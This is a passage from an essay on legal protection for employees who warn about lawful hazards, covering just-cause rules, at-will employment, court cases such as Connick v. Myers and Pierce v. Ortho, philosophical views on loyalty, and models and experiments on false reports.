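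A firm can often silence employees without firing anyone. Managers can let it be known that a subject is off limits and leave employees to infer the consequences of raising it. Estlund suspects this may be the most cost-effective approach, since it avoids a dismissal that could upset the staff or lead to a lawsuit.

A firm can also lose warnings it would have wanted to hear. If an engineer criticizes a manager's pet project, the manager may fire the engineer to avoid embarrassment, even though senior executives would have welcomed the criticism. Firms can guard against this by letting employees appeal to someone higher up, and many do. About 5% of private firms had internal disciplinary procedures for nonunion staff in the early 1960s, compared with about 47% in 1985. But executives nearly always keep the final decision, so an appeal is more likely to reverse a dismissal motivated by a supervisor's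 grudge than to protect someone whose warning threatens the executives.

### Proving the employer's motive

Even if a legislature protected warnings about lawful hazards, Estlund would expect many workers to stay silent, because the new protection would be one more exception to at-will employment. In *Wrongful Discharge Protections in an At-Will World*, Estlund (1996) compares these exceptions to a fleet of ships, some more seaworthy than others, on a stormy sea. In her earlier article, she imagines a country that guarantees free speech but lets the government imprison anyone without giving a reason. Prisoners who think they were jailed for criticizing the government may sue, but they must prove it. Few people would feel free to speak there, and she thinks at-will workers are in much the same position.

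A firm controls most of the evidence about its motive for a dismissal, and it can usually find an excuse. Few employees have perfect records, so a firm that knows the law can point to a missed deadline or a poor review. Even if public employees prove that their speech was one reason for their dismissal, the government wins if it can show that it would have fired them anyway.

Many cases never get that far. Lawyers who work for a share of the award have little reason to take a case with small lost earnings, which leaves out most low-paid workers. Government agencies also reject many complaints. Estlund cites figures for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which alone can enforce the federal ban on retaliation for complaints about workplace safety. Of 3,600 complaints in fiscal year 1989, it dismissed 69% immediately or after an initial screening and found merit in only 16%.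 Some of the rejected complaints were surely weak, but others may have been sound and merely hard to prove. Delay is a further problem, since a fully litigated discrimination case under the National Labor Relations Act took three years on average.

An engineer deciding whether to speak can foresee all this. The few who speak anyway may be unusually brave or stubborn. Estlund worries that colleagues then regard them as odd and find even a sound warning less persuasive.

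### Just cause as an alternative rule

Estlund would give all workers the just-cause protection common in union contracts. The employer would have to give a reason for a dismissal and, if the worker challenged it, convince an impartial decision-maker that the reason was true and serious enough. In unionized workplaces, the union can take a dismissal to an arbitrator whom both sides have chosen, and the arbitrator can reinstate the worker with back pay. The process may take only two to four months.

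An engineer who lost a job soon after giving a warning would then no longer have to prove the reason. A false excuse would be harder to sustain, because a firm that blamed poor work would have to produce evidence of it, and the engineer could ask whether the firm had raised the problem before and whether it had treated other engineers with similar records the same way.

A just-cause rule is particularly useful when the hazard is lawful. In the later essay that The Volokh Conspiracy excerpted, Estlund notes that such a rule protects workers without requiring anyone to define exactly which speech the law protects. A judge could ask whether Coward's answer was a good reason to fire her without first finding a public policy against understaffing. An employer would struggle to show that one honest answer to a supervisor's question was serious misconduct.

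The rule would help less if the firm admitted that it fired the engineer for objecting, because the arbitrator would then have to decide whether persistent objection, or a disclosure to a journalist, was just cause. Until about 1970, according to research that Estlund cites, many whistleblowers who had gone public lost in arbitration because their employers persuaded the arbitrator that they had been disloyal. She expects that attitudes have changed, but found few later decisions to test this. Her proposal would also leave employers substantial freedom to define just cause through their own rules, which might forbid external disclosure. Estlund's *Free Speech Rights That Work at Work* (2007), which proposes a similar system for public employees, leaves open whether that system would defer too much to managers to protect whistleblowers.

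The rule would not stop milder punishments either. In the 1992 survey, 37% of the federal employees who had reported wrongdoing believed they had suffered retaliation. They mostly described poor appraisals, shunning, harassment and worse assignments, and only about 1% said they had been fired. The survey left out people who no longer worked for the government, so it must have missed many dismissals. Even so, the employees surveyed had some of the strongest job security in the country, and many still kept quiet about wrongdoing they saw.

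In 1995 Estlund knew of no study that had tested whether job security makes employees speak more freely. Her best comparison was between workplaces with and without unions. Workers report safety violations more often where there is a union, but this may be because the union can advise them and speak for them as a group, rather than because their jobs are more secure.

The most obvious objection is that a just-cause rule would cover far more than dismissals over warnings. An employer who fired a salesperson for missing targets or an engineer for always being late would have to keep records and perhaps defend the decision at a hearing. Estlund concedes that only a very small share of dismissals probably involve speech the law aims to protect, and that a universal rule could look like a big, intrusive solution to a relatively small problem. The rule could also hurt workers if it led employers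 to hire fewer people. Autor and colleagues found a modest drop in employment where courts began to treat personnel handbooks and similar assurances as promises of job security, but no robust effect from the narrower public policy exception.

Estlund replies that the existing system is also expensive and provides little protection. She suggests that employers accept just cause and quick arbitration in return for freedom from most wrongful-dismissal lawsuits. This trade might appeal to a firm that fears such lawsuits. But in a state that doesn't protect warnings about lawful hazards, a firm has little reason to fear a suit over one, so it would gain less from the trade. Estlund argues that freer speech is a benefit mostly ignored in the debate over at-will employment, but she doesn't claim that it would justify a universal just-cause rule by itself.

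A legislature could instead protect only warnings about danger and otherwise leave at-will employment unchanged. That would interfere with far fewer dismissals, but someone would still have to establish why the firm fired the worker. Estlund considers a compromise that would give public employees notice of the charges and a prompt, inexpensive hearing on whether the dismissal was retaliation. It would cost less than a full just-cause rule, but the employee would still have to prove the employer's motive.

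## The case for employer discretion: contract, working order and loyalty

A just-cause rule, or a statute that protects only warnings, would have a judge or an arbitrator examine why a firm dismissed someone. Defenders of at-will employment think the burdens of this examination outweigh its benefits, and that employers and workers usually have good reason to leave it out of their contracts. They also argue that keeping a critic on staff can disrupt the firm's work, and that an employee who publicly attacks the firm's product has betrayed the firm.

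### A contract that suits both sides

Epstein's *In Defense of the Contract at Will* (1984) finds that fairness and the effect on wealth strongly favor the at-will contract, and that the distribution of wealth does too, if it offers any guidance at all. He measures the benefits when the two sides make the contract rather than when they fall out. One harsh dismissal is therefore weak evidence against the rule, since a worker may sensibly accept a small risk of one for a job that is easier to get and easier to leave.

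Epstein would leave a firm and a worker free to agree on a fixed term, severance pay or dismissal only for cause. He objects to laws that forbid the at-will contract and to courts that read job security into a contract that doesn't mention it.

He argues that so many people choose the contract because it protects each side from the other. The firm worries that the worker will slack off in ways no court could measure, and the worker worries that the firm will pile on duties or let conditions get worse. The firm can respond by dismissing the worker, and the worker by quitting, without a hearing. If dismissal needed a cause, the firm would have to justify it to an outsider who had never seen the worker on the job. Workers would bear part of the cost through lower wages, including the many who never have a dispute. The firm also has a reason not to fire good people on a whim, since a reputation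 for doing so would lose it staff and recruits.

The same reasoning applies to warnings. An engineer who wants to be free to criticize can look for a firm that promises to protect its critics. If that promise is worth more to engineers than it costs firms, some firms will offer it. If hardly any firms offer it, a follower of Epstein would infer that most engineers prefer higher pay to that protection.

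The Economic Policy Institute doubts that quitting is much of a threat, since fewer people leave when firms cut wages than economic theory predicts. This objection is weaker for an engineer whom several companies want to hire.

A better reply, which also covers well-paid engineers, is that Epstein's argument shows at most that the contract suits the two sides who sign it, while the harm from a suppressed warning falls on strangers. At-will dismissal is cheap partly because nobody has to find out the reason for it, but those strangers have an interest in knowing if an engineer was dismissed for finding a dangerous fault. A firm's reputation does little to protect them, since it reflects how the firm treats its staff, and some applicants may prefer a firm that dismisses people who delay its launches.

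Defenders of the contract can answer that if a product endangers strangers, the law should deal with the product. Legislators can ban it, require tests or let victims sue without changing employment contracts. Nearly every business decision affects outsiders somehow, so a legislature that rewrote contracts whenever this happened would leave few of them intact. This answer is strong where regulators can discover the danger themselves, but much weaker where they depend on the engineer to tell them.

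Even so, the effects of firings on third parties justify fewer limits on at-will employment than some critics want. A salesperson fired for missing targets suffers a loss that a contract could have covered, so Epstein's case for leaving such matters to the parties still holds. Effects on third parties support an exception for warnings of danger, but a general just-cause rule needs other reasons, such as Estlund's point that workers can rarely prove why they lost their jobs.

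### Disruption

Managers and colleagues have to keep working with a critic whom the law protects. American judges have considered the difficulties this can cause mainly in cases about public employees. The leading case on disruption is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connick v. Myers* (1983).

Sheila Myers had prosecuted criminal cases in New Orleans for five and a half years when the district attorney, Harry Connick, decided to transfer her to another section of the court. She objected, partly because she had helped counsel people on probation in that section and feared a conflict of interest. When a supervisor suggested that her colleagues did not share her other complaints about the office, Myers said she would do some research. She wrote a questionnaire that night and gave it to fifteen colleagues the next day. It asked about transfers, morale, the need for a grievance committee, whether they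 trusted particular supervisors and whether they felt pressure to work in political campaigns. The supervisor phoned Connick to report a "mini-insurrection", and Connick fired her. He said he fired her for refusing the transfer, but the trial judge found that the questionnaire was the real reason.

Myers won in the lower courts but lost in the Supreme Court, five to four. Under Justice White's opinion, a court weighs the employee's interest against the government's only if the employee was speaking about a matter of public concern. Otherwise the employee will almost always lose. White thought only the question about political campaigns was of public concern, and that outsiders would have learned nothing from the rest of the questionnaire except that one employee was unhappy.

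The trial judge had wanted clear proof that the questionnaire substantially interfered with the office's work, but the Supreme Court called this too heavy a burden. It was enough that Connick reasonably believed the questionnaire would disrupt the office, undermine his authority and destroy close working relationships. His fears were more credible because Myers had handed it out at the office, right after a quarrel with him.

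One practical reason to trust the employer's prediction is that a manager who may act only after a team has fallen apart will be too late to save it. Another is that people who work closely together can sense trouble they couldn't prove to a judge.

Under *Connick*, however, an employer must make a stronger showing when the employee's speech matters more to the public. If a legislature applied this rule to private firms, an engineer who reported that a chatbot explains how to build a bomb would have a better chance of winning than Myers had. The engineer would not need to go public, either. In 1979 the Court had held that the First Amendment also covers a public employee who complains privately to her employer, in that case about policies she thought racially discriminatory. If the legislature also adopted the later exclusion of speech that is part of the job, that would still be a serious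 obstacle.

Estlund objects that *Connick* gives an employer's fears more weight than courts usually do when the government wants to suppress speech. She also criticizes what she calls "cliff effects", where a slight difference in whether a remark counts as a matter of public concern decides whether the employee can bring a full federal lawsuit or has no constitutional claim. Justice Brennan, writing for the four dissenters in 1983, thought it was wrong to defer so heavily to the employer when employees criticize how their own agency operates.

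One detail of the case supports Brennan. Connick particularly disliked the question about political campaigns because he thought it would do damage if the press found out. That fear of embarrassment has little to do with whether prosecutors can work together. It was also the only question that the majority thought was of public concern. Under a rule that relies on the employer's own account of disruption, an employer can easily present embarrassment as a teamwork problem.

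A true warning is also supposed to disrupt something. Suppose a firm delays a release for a month because an engineer has shown that the product is dangerous. The delay costs the firm money, but it makes the public safer. If a court counted the delay against the engineer, the warnings with the greatest effect would get the least protection.

Other disruption comes from the engineer's behavior, which might include refusing unrelated work, accusing colleagues without evidence of lying, or reopening the same decision at every meeting with nothing new to say. An employer can fairly object to this, because the engineer could have given the same warning without it. A sensible version of the *Connick* test would therefore count the disruption the engineer could have avoided and leave out any caused by investigating and fixing the hazard.

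Courts would find this line hard to draw. Colleagues may stop trusting an engineer simply for being right about their work. If the warning is mistaken, the delay it causes benefits nobody. New Jersey's highest court raised this concern in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), fearing chaos if one doctor's conscience could halt a company's research.

### The price of silence

Whistleblowing might also do harm that would not come up in a court case. Friebel and Guriev (2012), in *Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms*, argue that the possibility of it can make people inside a firm work less hard, even if nobody ever blows the whistle. An earlier version, *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms* (2005), sets out the full model.

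In the model, a chief executive runs a firm with two divisions, each with its own manager. Each division produces either one unit of output or nothing, and it is more likely to produce the unit if its manager works harder. The executive sees both results and reports the total to investors. Each manager sees only one division's result, and the managers do not share what they see. The executive owns shares that can be sold soon after the report, and investors believe the report, so the executive can profit by exaggerating. Exaggerating by one unit costs the firm something later, and exaggerating by two would cost too much.

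Suppose one division succeeds, the other fails, and the executive reports a total of two. The manager who failed knows this is a lie, because a total of two would require both divisions to succeed. The manager who succeeded can't tell. If both divisions fail and the executive reports a total of one, neither manager can prove anything, since each may think the other produced the unit. If both succeed, the report is true. So only a manager whose own division has failed can ever have proof of a lie.

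That manager can threaten to show investors the evidence, and the executive pays for silence. Let *w* be the bonus a manager earns for success, *b* the payment for silence, and *e* each manager's effort, measured as the probability of success. A manager who works harder is more likely to earn *w* but less likely to collect *b*, which is available only if this manager fails and the other succeeds. The extra reward for succeeding is therefore *w* − *eb*, compared with *w* in an honest firm, so managers have less reason to avoid failure.

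In a numerical example from Friebel and Guriev, an executive exaggerates the firm's successes and splits the gains equally with a manager who stays silent. Effort falls from 0.5 in an honest firm to 0.31 in a dishonest one, and the firm's final value falls from 0.5 to 0.083. But the payment for silence causes little of this. Of the lost value, 0.3 is the later cost to the firm that they assume for an exaggeration. With the payment set to zero in their equations, effort still falls to 0.33, so the payment accounts for only about an eighth of the lost effort. The rest of the lost effort follows from the plan to lie, because an executive who will report two successes whenever there is at least one has less reason to pay for a second real one.

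An executive can pay for managers' silence with stock options instead of a cash bribe, so that they too profit from an inflated share price. Promotion can also keep managers quiet, though it rewards them for having failed. The executive might even watch the managers less closely, because a manager who has been stealing can't safely accuse anyone else.

In 2005 Friebel and Guriev said that manipulating earnings destroys incentives, and by 2012 they said that potential whistleblowing undermines them. Both statements describe the same mechanism, but the earlier one seems fairer, because an honest executive would have nothing to hide and no one to pay for silence. In their example, owners who plan to keep more than about 65% of the shares prefer an honest executive, because they will bear the later losses. Giving managers more bargaining power can lower that threshold, so that more owners prefer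 honesty. Friebel and Guriev therefore expected the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to make manipulation rarer. Where it still happened, they expected managers to demand more for their silence and effort to fall further, and they could not say whether society would gain overall.

How far the argument applies to lawful hazards depends on who finds the evidence. An engineer whose own safety filter doesn't work might resemble the manager who failed. But an engineer who tests the product finds faults by doing the job well, and would have more reason to look for them if reporting were safer. The model also leaves out people whom a warning might save from injury, such as the users of a dangerous product.

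A simpler worry is that weak performers will invent warnings to make themselves hard to fire. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017) tested this in a laboratory experiment. When protection depended only on what the employee believed, employees made more reports, both truthful and fraudulent, and the fraudulent ones gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. A stricter rule that based protection on the facts reduced these problems, but it would also deny protection to honest people who turn out to be wrong, whom a reasonable-belief standard protects.

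Strong incentives to report may also change what managers tell their staff. Banerjee and colleagues describe a model by Nan and Zheng (2023) in which a manager who discovers a product defect decides whether to tell an employee, who could then fix it or report it. A very strong incentive to report makes the manager less willing to tell the employee, so fewer defects get fixed. In Banerjee and colleagues' own model, such distortion does the most damage in firms whose staff need a shared, accurate understanding of a project, and requiring more public disclosure works better than strengthening incentives. Firms might also hire fewer people. According to De Mot (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, an employer may turn down a productive worker for fear that the worker will later report it for breaking the law.

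These results are theoretical and mostly concern what happens when the rewards for reporting grow. A ban on retaliation offers no reward, but it does make reporting safer, so it might have some of the same effects, probably in weaker form.

### Disloyalty in labor law

An employer may see a public warning as a betrayal even if it disrupts nothing. American labor law has given this view some support since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Labor Board v. Electrical Workers* (1953), which lawyers usually call *Jefferson Standard* after the broadcasting company that won.

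*National Labor Relations Board v. Local 1229* involved the company that ran the station WBT in Charlotte, North Carolina. The technicians' union reached an impasse with the company over a new contract and began peaceful picketing. After six weeks, the technicians also handed out leaflets attacking the station's programs. According to a case summary by VanHofwegen, the leaflets accused the station of treating Charlotte as a second-class community by showing only recorded programs and nothing local on its television service. They were signed "WBT Technicians" and did not mention the labor dispute. The company fired ten technicians.

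The National Labor Relations Act protects workers who act together over their working conditions, but it does not require an employer to take back anyone it fired "for cause". The Court held, by six votes to three, that these dismissals were for cause. Justice Burton wrote that there is "no more elemental cause for discharge" than disloyalty to one's employer. The technicians had not gone on strike, and while still on full pay they had attacked the product they helped make, over questions of finance and programming that were for management to decide. They did not mention the dispute in the leaflets, so they were not asking the public to take their side in it. Burton added that even if the leaflets had been part of the dispute, the technicians would have lost their protection because of the way they made the attack.

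Justice Frankfurter, joined by Justices Black and Douglas, dissented in *National Labor Relations Board v. Local Union No. 1229*. The appeals court had found that the Labor Board applied the wrong standard and had asked it to explain itself further, and Frankfurter saw no reason to overrule that request. He also distrusted disloyalty as a legal test, because many ordinary union tactics would look disloyal between friends, and because the word was so vague that it would leave too much to the personal views of judges and Board members.

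The case was about dull television, so the Court had no public danger to weigh against the company's interests. But it held that the technicians had a weaker case because they had talked about the product rather than their own working conditions. By that logic, an engineer who warns the public only for the public's sake has a weaker claim under the Act than one who wants something from the employer.

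In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), workers who supported a union were campaigning for paid sick leave at the ten Jimmy John's sandwich shops that MikLin ran around Minneapolis. They used posters with pictures of two identical sandwiches, one supposedly made by a healthy worker and the other by a sick one. On the posters, they asked whether customers could tell the difference and explained that the staff had no paid sick days. MikLin fired six workers and gave written warnings to three others.

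The Labor Board sided with the workers, and a panel of the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. The full court then reversed the panel on the dismissals. The Board considered criticism that workers openly tied to a labor dispute protected unless it was maliciously false. The court held that this rule gave too little effect to *Jefferson Standard*, and that workers could lose protection even without malice if they disparaged the product in a way reasonably calculated to hurt the company's reputation and income. The majority considered the posters misleading and thought customers would remember the idea of contaminated sandwiches long after any dispute over sick leave had ended. Judge Kelly dissented. Unlike the leaflets in Charlotte, these posters told the public exactly what the workers wanted and why customers should care.

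The Supreme Court has never overruled *Jefferson Standard*, and appeals courts differ over how far it reaches. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit upheld a Board ruling for satellite-television installers who had told a news program that their employer wanted them to mislead customers. In 2021 the First Circuit upheld a ruling for a Maine hospital worker fired after she wrote to a newspaper about short staffing. Both disputes involved working conditions as well as the interests of customers or patients. *MikLin* binds only the federal courts in seven central states.

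Losing the Act's protection does not make a warning illegal, but it returns the worker to at-will employment, though another statute may still help. Even so, the reasoning in *MikLin* would be a poor model for a law about hazards. If an accurate poster leads customers to stop buying the sandwiches, the firm loses money because customers have judged a risk to themselves. The court's concern that the posters were misleading is stronger, since a false food scare can ruin a small business that has done nothing wrong. A legislature could address that concern by protecting only workers who had reasonable grounds for what they said. This would be stricter than the Board's rule, which excuses honest carelessness, and it would not treat harm to the firm's income as evidence of disloyalty.

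### Loyalty as a moral duty

Most people would think less of someone who publicly attacked an employer without good reason, whatever the law said. Philosophers disagree about why. In her 1980 essay *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility*, Sissela Bok describes whistleblowing as a form of dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation against particular people. The whistleblower resembles a player who, though not the referee, stops the game by blowing a whistle on their own team.

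Bok thinks each element of whistleblowing brings its own duty. Public dissenters should first check their facts. Before breaching loyalty, they should look for other ways to solve the problem, because going public can do great damage to colleagues and the institution. They also owe fairness to those they accuse, including examining their own motives and, if possible, speaking openly instead of anonymously. These are mostly duties to people, such as colleagues. If an engineer goes to a newspaper, colleagues who had no say in the decision that alarmed the engineer may lose their jobs or find reporters at the door.

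Ronald Duska, in *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty* (1985), denies that whistleblowing breaches loyalty to the company. He argues that loyalty belongs to relationships in which people make sacrifices for each other without expecting a reward, as in a family. A company employs people to make money and will let them go when that suits it better. Employees who feel loyal to it have mistaken an exchange for something deeper, and the company can exploit the mistake. He also rejects the comparison with a team, because what a business does affects people who never agreed to take part. An employee therefore needs no special excuse for warning them. He thinks the question that needs discussion is how much an employee must risk to do so.

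Duska and Epstein both describe employment as an exchange that either side will end when it no longer benefits from it. This makes it hard to defend the at-will rule with Epstein's argument and then condemn a whistleblower for disloyalty in any deep sense, because a firm that reserves the right to dismiss people for no reason has not offered them a relationship that calls for sacrifice.

Employees still have a more modest duty to their employer. By taking a salary to help make and sell a product, they agree, at least implicitly, not to undermine it for frivolous reasons while they are being paid. The technicians in Charlotte arguably broke that agreement, since recorded programs put nobody in danger. But an agreement between two parties can't settle what either of them owes to a stranger who may get hurt. Duska's argument also doesn't affect what employees owe one another, which was much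 of Bok's concern.

Robert Larmer answered Duska in 1992, in an article with the same title. He argues that loyalty does not have to be mutual, since a person can be loyal to a friend who is not loyal in return. An employee can therefore be loyal to a company that cares nothing for its staff. But being loyal means serving someone's real interests, which may differ from what that person wants. Larmer believes that acting immorally is never in anyone's real interest. On this view, an employee who exposes a company's wrongdoing may be more loyal to it than colleagues who look away.

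Enron fits Larmer's argument well, because an employee who exposed its accounts early enough might have saved the company. A lawful hazard fits less well, because the firm will usually deny doing anything wrong, and may be right. The product may also keep earning money for years if the injuries are hard to trace. An engineer who claimed to be acting in the firm's real interest would have to assume that releasing the product was wrong, which is the point in dispute.

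None of the three philosophers thinks loyalty forbids all warnings to outsiders. Duska thinks employees owe the company no loyalty, Larmer thinks a warning can express loyalty, and Bok thinks loyalty can give way to a serious threat to the public. Bok gives the most useful account of what an employee should do before going outside the firm. She thinks an employee should normally try internal channels first, because this gives the firm a chance to fix the problem and colleagues a chance to correct a mistake. She allows exceptions when there is too little time, or when the people in charge are so corrupt that they would silence the warning. She also expects the danger to be specific and fairly close. A vague fear about what a technology might do one day would not meet that condition, although a set of failed tests might.

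If loyalty mainly requires employees to raise concerns internally first, it does not support dismissing them for doing so. Kim, Gruendel and the nurse Catherine Coward all say they raised their concerns with the people they worked for. Firms that punish such warnings also weaken their claim to hear about problems first, because employees who have seen a colleague dismissed after talking to a manager have good reason to think that Bok's exception applies to them.

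Loyalty can also affect whom an employee tells and how much. A confidential report to a regulator exposes the firm less than a newspaper interview, and an engineer can hand over test results without revealing the product's design. Tyler Shultz arguably showed Theranos all the loyalty he owed it, since he wrote to a state regulator, to a company director and to the chief executive before he spoke at length to a reporter.

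The hardest case for Bok's approach is a firm that behaves well. Suppose senior managers read the engineer's results, take the danger seriously, consult other experts and still decide to release the product, as the law allows. If loyalty means deferring to a decision made in good faith, the engineer should now keep quiet or resign. If it means giving the firm a fair chance to respond, the engineer has already done so and may go to a regulator. The second reading seems better, because the managers' good faith doesn't protect the product's users if the managers are wrong. But the engineer may be wrong instead, and neither reading of loyalty helps determine who is right.

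## When one employee judges a risk differently from the firm

In 1975 Grace Pierce, a physician at the Ortho Pharmaceutical Corporation, objected to a drug that the rest of her team had decided to develop. Her colleagues had the same information but disagreed with her about what to do. Some people fear that legal protection for employees who object would replace the firm's estimate of a risk with one employee's. Her lawsuit is a useful test of that fear because nobody involved could say with confidence which side was right.

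### Pierce's objection

According to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's majority opinion in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), Pierce ran one of the three main sections of Ortho's medical research department. She was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid drug for diarrhea in infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, a sweetener that some scientists suspected of causing cancer. It resembled a formula on sale in Europe, but the team agreed at first that it was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months.

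By late March everyone except Pierce had decided to go ahead with the original formula, apparently because the marketing division wanted it. Ortho would ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people. Pierce sent the team a memo saying this was unjustified while doctors disagreed about saccharin. She then told her supervisor, Samuel Pasquale, that continuing the work would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it.

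Pasquale took Pierce off the project and asked her to choose others. At a meeting in June, she learned that he and other managers thought poorly of her competence and productivity and did not consider her promotable. She resigned the next day. In its 1979 ruling, *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corporation*, an intermediate appeals court noted that her supervisor had not criticized her in this way before. The state supreme court assumed for the sake of argument that she lost her job only because of the dispute over the drug.

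The judges used Pierce's case to create New Jersey's public policy exception, and they accepted that a professional code of ethics could sometimes support a claim. But they ruled six to one against her, without letting her case go to trial. She had never argued that saccharin was harmful, only that it was controversial. When a lawyer asked her under oath whether she thought the drug was unsafe, she said she didn't know. She also accepted that Pasquale was entitled to his own opinion.

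Justice Pollock, writing for the majority, saw the dispute as a difference of medical opinion in which Pierce expected Ortho to adopt hers. He thought drug research would become chaotic if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued. Ortho could not give the drug to a patient until the FDA had reviewed the plan, so Pierce could not have harmed anyone by staying on the project. Where no clear public policy forbids the research, Pollock would leave its limits to the FDA, to lawsuits by injured patients and to the company's sense of responsibility.

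### Why the firm might deserve the last word

Pollock's argument can hold even if managers are no wiser than their staff. When qualified people disagree about a danger and the law doesn't settle the question, someone still has to decide whether to go ahead. Managers are accountable for that decision because regulators can refuse approval, injured people can sue, and owners can replace the managers. An employee who objects is accountable for very little. If Ortho had waited for the new formula, children would have gone longer without a useful drug, and their parents could not have sued Pierce for the delay.

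Judging risks is also part of many people's jobs. A safety engineer who objects to one harmless product after another is doing the job badly, and a firm could reasonably want to replace them. If the law protected every objection, the firm would find it harder to respond to poor judgment.

Pollock discussed an earlier Pennsylvania case in which U.S. Steel fired a salesman for telling managers that a new product was dangerous. The salesman lost partly because he was not qualified to judge a technical question. Pierce was qualified, but she lost because other qualified people disagreed with her. The two rulings give little protection to employees who warn about lawful hazards, because experts usually have not yet agreed about a new danger.

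The firm's accountability also has gaps. Justice Pashman, the lone dissenter in Pierce's case, pointed out that the FDA might never learn that a safer formula was three months away. Patients would also have had trouble suing, because someone who developed cancer decades later could hardly trace it to a few doses of medicine in infancy. The FDA and the courts could therefore hold Ortho to account only if they had information that few people besides Pierce and her colleagues had.

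### Warnings, refusals and vetoes

Pashman's main reply to the fear of chaos was that Pierce had not asked for the power to stop anything. She wanted to state her view and stay out of work she thought unethical. Ortho gave the work to other people and carried on. If the law had protected her memo, Pasquale could have read it, disagreed, and applied to the FDA the same afternoon.

But besides writing a memo, Pierce refused to do the work, and the majority's rule is about refusals. An employer who must keep someone on after a refusal pays for work that person won't do, and may have nobody else to do it. Pierce was the only doctor on her team, and a smaller company than Ortho might have struggled to replace her.

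There is therefore good reason to protect warnings more broadly than refusals. A law might, for example, let employees decline a task but require them to accept other suitable work. Ortho arguably came close to meeting that standard when Pasquale offered Pierce other projects at the same salary. Under such a law, the case would have depended on whether the sudden criticism of her abilities was honest or a punishment for objecting, which a jury could have tried to decide.

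The majority also thought it important that nobody was about to take the drug. Pashman asked whether Pierce should have waited until the first infant was in front of her, ready for a dose with 44 times the concentration of saccharin then permitted in soda. He thought she should at least have had a chance to show that the research broke a recognized code of medical ethics. He listed several, including the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, which limits experiments on people according to their risks and benefits. His point about timing applies to warnings in general, because an early objection is easier to act on, although it comes when the evidence of danger is weakest.

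Even a protected memo puts some pressure on a firm. If the product later hurts someone, the victim's lawyers may find the memo and use it to show that managers knew of the danger, so a cautious firm might drop a good product because of a mistaken warning. This pressure is much weaker than a veto, but it could still do harm if most warnings were wrong.

### How often a lone objector is right

A careful employee's objections may be wrong more often than right. Suppose a company runs 1,000 projects and 2% of them, or 20, are hazardous. An employee who reviews them all objects to 80% of the hazardous projects and 5% of the safe ones. That makes 16 correct objections and, among the 980 safe projects, 49 mistaken ones. Only 16 of the 65 objections, or about 25%, are right.

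Now suppose a colleague with the same record also reviews the projects, and the two make their mistakes independently. They will both object to about 13 hazardous projects and only two or three safe ones, so about 84% of their joint objections will be right.

| Who objects | Hazardous projects | Safe projects | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employee | 16 | 49 | 25% |
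| Two employees, with independent errors | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |
| Two employees who share half their false alarms | 12.8 | 24.5 | 34% |
| One employee, when an independent colleague sees no danger | 3.2 | 46.6 | 6% |

The 84% is too high for most workplaces, because colleagues' mistakes are rarely independent. Two engineers may have learned the same methods, relied on the same faulty test or persuaded each other that there was a problem. They may also have joined a safety team because they already shared a belief about the technology, which matters in a field like AI, where experts disagree widely about the risks. If the second employee repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the share of joint objections that are correct falls from 84% to 34%. A petition with twenty signatures may therefore be little stronger as evidence than a memo with one, unless the signers reached their views separately.

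Agreement with the firm needs the same scrutiny. In the example, if an independent colleague reviews the project and sees no danger, the chance that the objector is right falls to about 6%. Pierce's whole team disagreed with her, but they had earlier shared her view that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and they changed their minds after the marketing division intervened. Unless they had learned something new about saccharin, their later agreement with Ortho was weak evidence that the drug was safe.

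A firm can also have good reason to look into a warning that is probably wrong. Suppose each hazardous project would do $5 million of harm to outsiders, and a $200,000 inquiry reliably identifies hazardous projects. With no objection, the chance of a hazard is 2%, so an inquiry would prevent $100,000 of harm on average and isn't worth its cost. After one objection, the chance is 25%, and an inquiry would prevent about $1.2 million of harm on average. Even if the chance were only 6%, it would prevent roughly $320,000 of harm, which is still more than the inquiry costs.

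Cancelling every project that drew an objection would be a mistake, though. If a safe project is worth $2 million, cancelling all 65 would prevent $80 million of harm but lose at least $98 million in useful products. Investigating all 65 would cost $13 million and prevent the same harm. This supports Pollock's view that one employee should not be able to stop a project, but it is not a reason to dismiss the employee for objecting.

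The answer depends heavily on how often the employee objects to safe projects. If that rate rose from 5% to 20%, fewer than 8% of the objections would be right. Employers fear that legal protection would cause such an increase. A law that covered only warnings of serious danger, as some AI bills would, might exclude trivial complaints but would not stop anyone from exaggerating.

### Whether protection attracts false reports

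*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) describes the laboratory experiment on this question. The experiment had 600 participants, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg, who earned about 21 euros each. In each of 30 rounds, a computer put them into groups of one employer, one employee, one prosecutor and one bystander, who made no decisions.

The employer could gain 50 points by breaking a fictitious law, at the bystander's expense. The employee could then ask the prosecutor to investigate, whether or not the employer was guilty. The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had made this request. An investigation always revealed whether the employer was guilty. A guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points, but a prosecutor who investigated an innocent employer lost points. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, unless the rules of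 that session protected the employee.

A strong employee produced 80 points, a weak one 30 and a replacement 70, so employers wanted to keep strong employees and replace weak ones. If any report brought protection, a weak employee could keep the job by accusing an innocent employer. The researchers compared no protection, protection for anyone who made a report, and protection only for those whose reports an investigation had confirmed.

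| Result | No protection | Any report protected | Only confirmed reports protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak employees who reported a guilty employer | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Strong employees who reported a guilty employer | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Weak employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Strong employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |
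| Employers of weak employees who broke the law | 38% | 39% | 20% |
| Employers of strong employees who broke the law | 42% | 56% | 46% |

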